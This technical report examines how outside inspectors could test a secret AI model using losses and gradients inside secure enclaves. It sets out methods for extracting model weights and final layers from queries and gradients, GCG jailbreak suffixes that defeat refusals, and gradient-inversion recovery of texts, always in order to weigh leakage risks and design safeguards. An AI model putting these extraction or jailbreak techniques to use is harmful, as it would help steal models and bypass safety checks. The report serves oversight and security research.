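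*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs for low-rank fine-tuning, the method Tinker uses. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of such systems, reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving an input gradient would probably take about as long, because the backward pass in fine-tuning already has to reach the added weights in the early layers.

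| Method | Tested on | Backward pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a loss (Liang and colleagues) | Separate operations, for models of up to 13 billion weights | No |
| Proof of a fine-tuning step (*VeriLoRA*) | Models with 3 to 13 billion weights | Yes |
| Exact repetition (Cankaya) | Inference on open models | No |
| Several providers and a referee (Arun and colleagues) | Training and inference on a model with about 1 billion weights | Yes |
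| Enclave (Trask and colleagues) | Inference on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | No |
| Taps and a sealed facility (Cankaya) | Not yet built | No |

Backward passes are harder to repeat exactly because some standard software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. Cankaya notes that fixed-order alternatives exist and that leading developers already prefer them for training. Arun and colleagues also fix the order, which adds about 60% overhead to training their test model. None of these tests returned an input gradient from a secret model to an outside inspector.

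This gap matters less for input gradients because the inspector can check them against losses. If a proof, a repeated calculation or an enclave shows that the losses came from the committed model, the spot check can link the gradients to that model too. The verified losses would have to include some at slightly altered embeddings. Liang and colleagues' system accepts only real tokens, so it would need changes to handle these.

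An inspector may not need to verify the gradients to trust a successful GCG search, because the model's reply shows whether the suffix works. If the search fails, though, false gradients might have made it miss good token swaps. An inspector who relies on parameter gradients can't use the spot check and needs a method that verifies the backward pass.

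## What do losses and gradients reveal about the hidden weights?

The developer's machine calculates every loss and gradient from the secret weights, so each number it returns carries some information about them. A rival state could use an inspection to collect that information, then try to work out the weights or train a model that behaves like the original. One query is enough to recover the weights of the simplest models, but nobody has recovered more than a small part of a large language model's weights.

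### Copying a small network from its gradients

A linear model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, such as $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$. Its input gradient is the same everywhere and equals the list of weights, here (3, −2), so a single gradient query is enough to copy the model.

The tea-and-coffee model is almost as easy to copy. Its loss on *coffee* is 1.31, so it gives *tea* a probability of 0.73. Dividing the input gradient, 0.37, by 0.73 gives 0.5, the difference between the two weights. The inspector can't recover the actual weights, 0.6 and 0.1, but a copy with weights of 0.5 and 0 produces exactly the same probabilities.

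Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Here is a network with two of them:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 3x_1 + 4x_2) + \max(0,\; 2x_1)$$

At the input (1, 1) both units are on, and the gradient is (5, 4). At (1, −1) the first unit is off, and the gradient is (2, 0). The difference, (3, 4), equals the first unit's weights.

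The gradient of such a network stays constant until a unit switches on or off. An attacker can therefore move along a straight line through the input space, use a binary search to find each point where the gradient changes, and subtract the gradients on either side. Each difference gives one unit's weights, except for their sign, which the attacker works out from the network's outputs at further points. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) extends the idea to networks with many outputs, showing that when one unit switches, the change in the gradients of all the outputs reveals the weights into and out of that unit.

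Milli and colleagues' method needs on the order of $h \log h$ gradient queries for a network with $h$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, however large $d$ is. With ordinary queries, which return only the network's output, an attacker would need at least on the order of $dh$. Gradients reduce the number of queries because each one contains $d$ numbers. They don't greatly reduce the total amount of data the attacker needs, which is at least one number for each of the network's $dh + h$ weights.

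The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. Language models usually break this condition. In the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, for example, each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) has 3,072 hidden units and 1,024 inputs.

For more complicated networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries instead of 1,000 ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. But for the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. When the attacker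 used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little.

An attacker can also copy a network exactly without access to its gradients, by changing the input slightly and measuring the output to estimate slopes. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this approach to extract a network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, with about 3 million queries. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. However, the network used only ReLU units and 64-bit arithmetic, and a model with a trillion weights is 10 million times larger.

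### The width and the final layer

The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector of activations, $a$, by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the vector of logits:

$$z = W a$$

The length of $a$ is the model's width. A model in the LLaMA family with 7 billion weights has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each of its logit vectors therefore contains 32,000 numbers but depends on only the 4,096 numbers in $a$. Once an attacker has collected 4,096 independent logit vectors, every new logit vector is a linear combination of them.

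Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to measure the width of models they could only query. They sent random prompts, collected the logit vectors and counted how many independent directions they covered. Rounding errors make the count inexact, but on this LLaMA model it came within 2 of the true width. The same calculation gives the attacker the final layer's weight matrix $W$ multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

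They tried the attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed all five widths:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

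OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not whole logit vectors, but it let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and read off the differences between each token and the reference. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) notes that commercial services typically return only the top 5 or 20 log-probabilities.

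An inspector who can measure the loss on any text doesn't need a logit bias. Subtracting the losses on two tokens after the same prompt gives the difference between their logits. To find a width of 10,000 this way, the inspector would need more than 10,000 prompts with more than 10,000 tokens scored after each, or over 100 million losses. A standard GCG search measures 256,000 losses. A limit of a million losses would rule out this attack on any model wider than about 1,000. But if the interface returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, a single document of a little over 10,000 tokens might be enough to find a width of 10,000.

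Knowing the width helps an attacker guess the model's size. Carlini and colleagues saw no other immediate practical use for the final layer.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) examines a refinement from an appendix to their study. Most language models rescale the activations to a fixed length just before the final layer, so the vectors $a$ all lie on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape gives extra information about $W$. An attacker who fits the ellipsoid can recover $W$ up to a rotation instead of an arbitrary linear change. On a toy model with a width of 64, this reduces the number of unknowns from 4,096 to 2,016. The attacker can't recover the rest from logits, because rotating the activations and rotating $W$ to match leaves every logit unchanged.

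Khilar also added random noise to the toy model's logits. The attack still found the correct width at every noise level, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Adding noise may therefore protect the final layer without hiding the width.

### The embedding table in a GCG search

The swap scores in GCG have the same structure as logits, because the scores at each position are the embedding table $E$, with one row per token, multiplied by the input gradient $g$:

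$$s = E g$$

The vector $s$ has one score for every token in the vocabulary, but it depends on only as many numbers as the model's width. Enough of these vectors should therefore reveal the width and the column space of $E$ (the set of all vectors $E$ can produce). This is derived from Carlini and colleagues' argument and is not a published attack.

For example, take a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2:

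$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{matrix} \textit{tea} \\ \textit{coffee} \\ \textit{milk} \\ \textit{water} \end{matrix}$$

The inspector sees the scores but not the gradients:

| Hidden gradient | *tea* | *coffee* | *milk* | *water* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third row of scores is twice the first plus the second. If every further row is also a combination of those two, the width is 2. In the columns, the score for *milk* is always the sum of the scores for *tea* and *coffee*, so its embedding must be the sum of theirs. Similarly, the embedding of *water* must be twice that of *tea* minus that of *coffee*.

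The scores don't determine $E$. If the developer doubled the first column of $E$ and halved the first number in every gradient, all the scores would stay the same. The inspector would know how the embeddings relate to one another but not the numbers the model uses.

That protection disappears if the interface returns the input gradient alongside the scores. Suppose the inspector knows that the gradients (1, 2) and (3, 1) gave *tea* scores of 1 and 3. If the embedding of *tea* is $(u, v)$, then

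$$u + 2v = 1, \qquad 3u + v = 3$$

and the only solution is (1, 0), the true embedding. With as many independent gradients as the model is wide, the inspector could calculate the whole table, apart from rounding errors. A soft-prompt search returns gradients and GCG returns scores, so a developer who allows both should make sure that the inspector can't get both for the same input.

The embedding table is a small part of a large model and isn't enough to run it. In some models, the embeddings and the final layer use the same matrix, so the scores and the logits reveal the same thing.

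### How much data leaves the machine

An exact copy of the weights must contain all the information in them, so the amount of data returned limits how much of the model an inspector could reconstruct exactly. The table assumes 16 bits per number, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix, and a model with a trillion weights and a width of 10,000.

| Data | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A million losses | 1 million | 2 MB |
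| Swap scores for one GCG step | 3 million | 6 MB |
| Input gradients for 500 steps of a soft-prompt search | 100 million | 200 MB |
| Swap scores for 500 GCG steps | 1.5 billion | 3 GB |
| The embedding table | 1.5 billion | 3 GB |
| One full parameter gradient | 1 trillion | 2 TB |
| The whole model | 1 trillion | 2 TB |

A 500-step GCG search that exports every score returns 10,000 score vectors. This number equals the model's width, so the search exports as much data as the embedding table contains. Scores from consecutive steps may be similar, so recovering the table's column space might take more than one search. A search on a narrower model, with a width of 4,096, would return enough vectors after 205 steps if they were all independent.

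A million losses take up a millionth as much space as the model, so they can't contain a copy of the weights, though they might reveal something valuable, such as how well the model knows a subject. The scores from one GCG search can't contain a copy either, because they come to 0.15% of the model's size and are mostly about a single matrix. This size limit doesn't rule out an imitation of the model, which can be much smaller than the original.

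### What parameter gradients expose

One full parameter gradient is as large as the model. It doesn't contain the weights directly, but it does reveal the activations inside the network. Consider a layer that multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, a^{\top}$$

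Each entry is one number from $\delta$ multiplied by one number from $a$. With $a = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$, the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 2 \\ -3 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows are multiples of (3, 4), so anyone who sees this gradient knows the activations up to a scale factor. At the final layer they can also find the scale, because $\delta$ is the model's probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) uses the same formula in reverse to calculate the final layer's gradient from the logits and a copy of $W$ stolen with Carlini and colleagues' method. When a prompt has several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one such product per token, which makes the activations harder to separate.

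The inspector could avoid this mixing by using very short prompts. The gradients would then reveal each layer's input, which depends on the previous layer's output. With enough prompts, an attacker might be able to fit the layers one at a time, which is much easier than fitting the whole network from its final output. Nobody has demonstrated this on a large language model, but the risk is a good reason for a developer to withhold raw parameter gradients and return only the predicted effect of a training step.

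### The layers in between

Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack beyond one layer. Earlier attacks on small networks don't work on language models, partly because language models accept tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount. Language models also contain attention heads and smooth functions instead of ReLU units, return numbers with limited precision, and are far larger. Gradient access removes the first obstacle if the interface accepts embeddings. Several studies from 2026 make progress on other obstacles, but only for separate parts of a model.

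The curvature of GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that many language models use, also reveals information about the weights, even though these functions have no switching points to search for. Hasan and Vassilev (2026) show in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* that the second derivatives of a feed-forward block's output are mixtures of terms that each come from one unit's weights. They attacked blocks with 64 inputs in small image models. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the units' weights with an average cosine of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. After they fitted the block's remaining weights and put the copy into the model, the model gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images.

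In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) attacked blocks from real language models with up to about a billion weights, including Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. When the blocks ran in 64-bit arithmetic, the recovered copies' outputs had a median error of less than 1%, although the Qwen and Llama tests covered only part of each block. When a Qwen block ran in 16-bit arithmetic, as it would in an ordinary service, the median error was 4.6% and only about 2% of the recovered weights matched exactly. The attacks took 9.9 million to 28.5 million queries per block.

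Both attacks require the attacker to feed chosen vectors directly into one block and read its raw output. A chat service doesn't allow that, and Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the model's final output remains unsolved.

An inspection interface could accidentally remove this difficulty. Inspectors might ask to overwrite and save activations, as NNsight allows, to use steering vectors or activation patching. If they can overwrite the input to a feed-forward block and save its output, they have isolated the block. Gradients at the block would further reduce the number of queries the attack needs, because the difference between two nearby gradients gives a whole row of second derivatives, whereas Shi and Fu needed four queries to estimate each entry. Unrestricted access to activations is therefore a greater concern for a developer than access to input gradients alone.

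Attention is easier to copy in theory. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple method for a model with one attention head. If the input is a single vector, all the attention goes to that vector, so the output reveals how the head transforms it. Pairs of vectors then reveal how the head divides attention between them. The method takes on the order of $d^2$ queries for a width of $d$.

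In attention with several heads, different weights can produce identical outputs, so no set of queries can identify the original weights. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, avoid this problem by merging heads that always attend in the same way. For $H$ remaining heads, their method takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, or about 2.1 billion for a single layer with 32 heads and a width of 4,096. They also extend the method to a one-layer transformer. Their guarantee of exact recovery assumes that the attacker can send any vector and receives the output without rounding.

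Khilar argues that even better methods couldn't recover some of the weights below the final layer, because those weights have no effect on the outputs. In a toy model, the inputs never used 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix, so those weights could change without affecting any output. But this does little to protect the developer, since a copy with different weights and the same outputs would be just as useful to a thief.

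No known attack combines these methods to recover a whole frontier model. This is only moderately reassuring about gradient access, because the attacks on language-model components assumed the attacker had no gradients. Researchers could use open models to test attacks with gradient access, since they can check the recovered weights against the real ones.

### Training an imitation

A state that wants a rival's capabilities doesn't need the exact weights, because it can collect answers from the rival's model and train its own model to give similar ones. This process, called distillation, already works to some extent through ordinary services. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six such attacks that need only text.

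Researchers disagree about how much these imitations learn. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) cite work that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, so matching it is weak evidence of how well a frontier system can be copied. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a study in which imitations mostly picked up the original's style and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities.

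Gradients could reduce the number of queries needed to imitate a model because they show how the model would respond to many small changes in the input, as well as to the input itself. The strongest evidence again comes from image classifiers. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, describes MEGEX, a method that needs no training images. It generates its own inputs and uses the target's gradients to choose informative ones. On CIFAR-10, MEGEX produced a copy with 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a similar method without gradients needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 92%.

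Oksuz and colleagues conclude that a service can hide its weights and still return gradients nearly as useful for copying the model as full access. But their test used 2.5 million gradient queries, as many as 5,000 standard GCG searches, and the target was a small classifier. An inspection with a modest limit on gradients would give an imitator far less information.

Language models provide some evidence too. Wang, Li and Sun (2022), in *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained small models to match a larger model's input gradients as well as its outputs. The small models performed better than those trained with earlier distillation methods, and behaved more like the larger model. However, the researchers had full access to the larger model and weren't trying to copy one with hidden weights.

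An outside imitator would have extra difficulty using input gradients, because they refer to the hidden model's embeddings, which the imitator's model doesn't share. Swap scores avoid this problem because they refer to tokens, so any model with the same vocabulary could be trained to reproduce them. GCG's swap scores may therefore be more useful to an imitator than the raw gradients they come from.

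In theory, logits alone might be enough to copy a model. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an attacker who can query a language model for its logits can efficiently learn a good copy of it, if the logits across many prompts and continuations form a matrix of approximately low rank. "Efficiently" means only that the number of queries grows polynomially, which could still be far too many in practice.

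The developer should judge how much an inspection adds to this risk by comparing an imitator who has the inspection data with one who has only the public service. Oksuz and colleagues recommend making such comparisons with everything else held fixed, and point out that many studies change several things at once. A few thousand gradients may add little if millions of people can already query the model. If the developer uses the model only internally, even the ordinary answers from an inspection would give a rival something it couldn't get elsewhere.

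## What else leaks, and how can a test limit what leaves the developer's machines?

Even if the weights stay secret, an inspection can reveal other things that each side would rather keep to itself. The inspector may learn:

- whether a particular text was in the training data
- what the model can do in areas the agreement doesn't cover
- prompts that defeat the safeguards on a model the public uses.

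The developer may learn:

- which texts are in the inspector's hazardous reference corpus
- how the inspector tests for danger, and which answers count as dangerous.

### Was a text in the training data?

Models tend to predict texts they trained on slightly better than similar new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a given text was in the training data. In the simplest version, the inspector measures the model's loss on the text and guesses "yes" if the loss is below some threshold. A government might try this if it suspected a developer in a rival country of training on stolen documents.

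Researchers usually score these guesses by AUC. For a test based on loss, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen new text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For ordinary text, the loss alone is almost useless for telling whether a model was trained on it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, tested open models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Using copies saved partway through training, they compared texts the models had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled order, so the two sets differed in no other way. The loss had an AUC of 0.506 to 0.513, where 0.5 is chance, with a standard error of about 0.013. Five other, more elaborate methods also did no better than chance.

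Earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many compared old documents with new ones. On one popular set of Wikipedia articles, a classifier that only counted words, without using the model, could identify 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. An inspector who compares losses on old and new documents could also mistake a difference in age for evidence that the model was trained on the old ones.

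A method that needs much more compute works a little better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models on random halves of a dataset. For each text, they compared the target model's loss with the losses of reference models that had trained on the text and of those that hadn't. This corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. On models with 10 million to 1 billion weights that had trained on each text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition helped, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model trained twice on half as much data. A rival state could hardly do this to a frontier model, because it would have to train many similar models without knowing the architecture or the data.

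Gradients may carry a stronger signal. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes a method that measures how large a text's gradients are, where in the model they occur and how concentrated they are. It did better than competing methods but was less accurate on a different dataset. Wang and colleagues did not test it.

Weak evidence about single texts can also add up. Suppose training on a text lowers its loss by a fifth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. If the inspector has 1,000 documents from one archive and 1,000 comparable documents that the model can't have seen, the expected difference between the two averages is 4.5 standard errors. The inspector could then be confident that the developer had trained on the archive, but not that it had trained on any particular document. The main difficulty is finding comparable documents.

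### Other abilities and working attacks

An inspector who can measure the loss on any text can test the model on any subject. The earlier comparison of brewing with baking took 200 passages. With an allowance of 10,000 passages, the inspector could cover 50 subjects, including ones of military or commercial interest that have nothing to do with the agreement. The developer would notice if it could read the passages, but the inspector has good reasons to hide them. An expert whom both sides trust could instead read the corpus and list the hashes of the permitted texts. The test program could then reject any text whose hash isn't listed.

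After a successful gradient search, the inspector also leaves with a suffix that gets past the model's refusals. If the public uses the same model, the suffix will work there too, and it may work on related models. A developer who also sees the suffix can block it or train the model to resist it, although another search may find a new one.

Ordinary testing carries this risk as well. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate the security risks of different kinds of access. Their report comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A rating of "high" means that the access is a main route to the harm, and that the harm would be significantly harder to cause without it. The table shows part of their matrix:

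| Kind of access | Model theft | Learning how to build a similar model | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

For jailbreaks, plain querying already has the highest rating. This fits the evidence that gradients add little to the search for ordinary refusal failures.

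The "high" rating for theft is less relevant to gradient access. Hurel and colleagues put reading activations and weights in the same row, and the main danger they list there is that someone copies the weights directly, which gradient access does not allow. An inspection agreement would need separate ratings for losses, input gradients and parameter gradients.

In another way, the matrix is too optimistic for an inspection between states. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, and many of the recommended protections are contractual, such as a duty to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. A company can sue an evaluator that breaks a contract, but it can do little to enforce one against a foreign government. Hurel and colleagues also list state-sponsored groups among the main model-theft threats, and here the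 inspector works for a state. They describe the ratings as indicative, and Google supported the project.

### How gradients can reveal the inspector's texts

If the inspector sends texts to the developer's machine unencrypted, the developer can read them and learn which knowledge the inspecting state considers dangerous, and perhaps some of the knowledge itself. It could also train the model to do badly on those texts. Test material can also get into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of this for about half of 31 models.

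A secure enclave can hide the texts while the model processes them. But the developer will probably want to read whatever leaves the enclave, to check that it doesn't contain weights. If that output includes parameter gradients, the developer may be able to work out the texts from them.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, demonstrated this on a different problem. Hospitals, for example, can train a shared model without showing one another their patients' records, by exchanging only parameter gradients. Many people believed that this was safe. Zhu and colleagues recovered the training examples as follows:

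1. The attacker starts with a dummy text made of random embeddings.
2. A forward and backward pass on the dummy text, using the same weights, gives its parameter gradient, $\nabla W'$.
3. The attacker compares this with the real gradient, $\nabla W$, by calculating the squared distance between them:

$$D = \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert^2$$

4. The attacker adjusts the dummy embeddings to make $D$ smaller, and repeats the process until the two gradients nearly match.
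5. Finally, the attacker replaces each embedding with the nearest real token.

The tea-and-coffee model shows why this works. Its gradient for $w_{tea}$ was 1.46. A developer who knows the weights, and knows that the target was *coffee*, can try different inputs to see which one produces this gradient. An embedding of 1 gives 0.62, and an embedding of 3 gives 2.45. An embedding of 2 gives 1.46, so the hidden word must be *hot*.

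Zhu and colleagues tried the attack on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. In their three examples, they recovered the sentences almost word for word within 30 rounds of adjustment. The gradient for the embedding table also reveals which tokens the inspector used, though not their order, without any search. Its rows are zero for every token that isn't in the text, unless the final layer uses the same table.

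Adding noise to the gradients can stop the attack, but in a test on images, enough noise to block it reduced the accuracy of the model in training from 76% to 45%. Rounding the gradients to 16 bits didn't block it. Setting the smallest values to zero worked better, once this removed more than about 20% of all the values.

Combining the gradients of many texts only partly protects them. An attack in *MineGrad* (2026) on low-rank fine-tuning, the method Tinker uses, recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens when the gradient combined 8 texts, and 42% to 52% when it combined 64. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovered meaningful text from gradients that combined up to 128 texts. These attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights (*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, 2026), as the developer does in an inspection.

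Even a loss can identify a text if the developer can guess where it came from. Suppose the inspector takes a passage from one of a million published papers, and the model's losses on candidate passages are spread evenly between 1 and 3. The developer can calculate all million losses itself. If the enclave returns the loss to six decimal places, there are 2 million possible values, so usually only one or two papers will match. With two decimal places, about 5,000 will match. Rounding helps hide the corpus, though it makes the inspector's spot checks on gradients less precise.

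### Four forms of output

The two sides can limit these leaks by agreeing in advance on what the developer's machine, or an enclave, will return. The table compares four options for a gradient search:

| Output | What the inspector can establish | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | Whether gradients and losses agree, which words affect an answer, and whether a suffix or soft prompt defeats a refusal | Data that could help to copy parts of the model, and, from parameter gradients, the inspector's texts |
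| Shortlists of tokens, with losses | Whether a GCG search defeats a refusal | Losses on every suffix tried, any successful suffix, and a little about the embedding table |
| The final suffix and its score | Whether an agreed search succeeded, and whether the suffix also works on the public service | A working attack |
| Pass or fail | Whether the result crossed an agreed threshold | One bit for each test |

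Full gradients give the inspector the most freedom to change methods partway through and check the numbers for consistency. Parameter gradients are the most dangerous output for both sides, because they reveal the network's activations to the inspector and the inspector's texts to the developer.

**Shortlists** are enough for GCG. With these alone, the inspector can't compare slopes with losses, but can measure whether shortlisted swaps do better on average than random ones. If they don't, the shortlists might be false, or the gradient might predict good swaps poorly on that model.

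**The final suffix** is easy to check, because the inspector can paste it into the public service. If it works there too, that is some evidence that the developer didn't supply a decoy model, though suffixes sometimes transfer between models. But if the inspector's own secret program runs beside the weights, it could smuggle out data in the suffix. A suffix of 20 tokens can carry up to 344 bits, which is far too little for a copy of the model but enough for a 256-bit encryption key. The developer should therefore insist on reading the search program or running a standard one.

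**A pass-or-fail result** leaks the least, but only if the inspector can't repeat the test with different thresholds. Suppose the true loss is between 0 and 4. The inspector could ask whether it is below 2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is below 1 or below 3, and keep halving the range. After ten answers they would know the loss to within 0.004. The two sides should fix the threshold and the number of tests before they start.

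An inspector who sees only a pass or fail can't tell whether the model's reply was correct or just compliant, so an agreed grader inside the enclave has to decide that. If the search fails, the inspector needs a second verdict, on a harmless target that some suffix is known to produce.

For most inspections of refusals, a good compromise would be to keep the suffixes inside the enclave and return only the number of requests on which the search succeeded. The inspector would learn how easily the safeguards fail without obtaining a working attack. If the developer later disputed the result, the two sides could examine a few examples together.

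### A fixed interface and a controlled exit

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, proposes a general system for this kind of test. It has three parts:

- Secure enclaves run the model and the evaluation.
- A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets the evaluator measure what happens inside the model without seeing the raw weights.
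- A controlled exit limits what leaves, and so how much of the model anyone could extract.

In a GCG search, for example, such an interface might only return the loss on a text and a shortlist of swaps. The exit could round each loss, count the results and stop releasing them at an agreed total. The proposal includes three ways to deploy the system, each with a different distribution of trust, since developers may not all accept the same one.

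The proposal describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface exists only as a design. This is a large gap, because the interface and the exit rules determine what the inspector can learn and what leaks. The proposal's next step would be a small pilot facility.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has described a similar system. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), its interface would let evaluators record and change activations, see which experts process each token, and calculate input gradients. Pour Demain has demonstrated activation recording inside an enclave, along with the rules on access and outgoing data.

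### The double-blind test of Gemini

The closest thing to a real inspection of this kind took place in 2026, but it did not use gradients. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on August 27, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. A technical paper by Trask and colleagues gives the details.

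In one of two tests, the auditing institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In the other, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

Google kept its weights and the code that runs the model secret from the evaluators. The evaluators kept their prompts secret from Google, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the responses either. OpenMined is the non-profit that makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. The process went roughly as follows:

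1. One side started the enclave, and both sides checked its attestation.
2. Each side uploaded its own material and code, encrypted.
3. Each side reviewed the other's code, parts of which could be hidden. Software was supposed to confirm that the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out.
4. Once both sides had approved, the enclave ran the prompts through the model and released the results.

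AVERI's staff then judged the responses themselves. Trask and colleagues report that the method worked but don't give the model's scores. The evaluators received only responses, so the pilot provides no evidence that an enclave can safely return losses, activations or gradients.

Trask and colleagues say that the human work of legal agreements and code review has replaced the extra computation as the main bottleneck. Gemini depends on Google's own software components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore accepted some code that they couldn't inspect or check against the approved list.

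An earlier trial in 2024 avoided this problem by using public material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each side could approve or refuse every computation, and that the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and data were ready. The time needed to negotiate and review the code would matter far more in an inspection between rivals.

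Gradient access could make the review easier or harder. A program that returns a loss or a shortlist is small and could be the same for every inspection. But the developer would have to add software for the backward pass, which the inspector would also need to review.

### What an enclave costs in speed and memory

An enclave slows a model down mainly because it encrypts the data that passes between the main processor and the GPU. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their set-up at less than 5%. Recording what happens inside the model slows it down more. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33% to 38% when it recorded activations with the open-source tool vLLM-Lens. For GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights running on eight GPUs, the overhead was 33.4%.

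The extra cost comes from how the tool makes the model run. Normally, the software records the long sequence of GPU operations needed for one token, then replays the whole sequence with a single instruction. vLLM-Lens has to copy activations out as each layer runs, so it switches the recording off, and the processor sends each instruction separately. Each message pays the cost of encryption. The table gives the detailed timings:

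| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording switched off, activations copied | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Almost all of the overhead appears as soon as the recording is off, before the tool copies anything. The percentages understate the total slowdown because the runs they use as a baseline are already slow. Copying activations in an enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as a normal run without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that a redesigned tool could avoid some of this slowdown by running only the layers under study the slow way.

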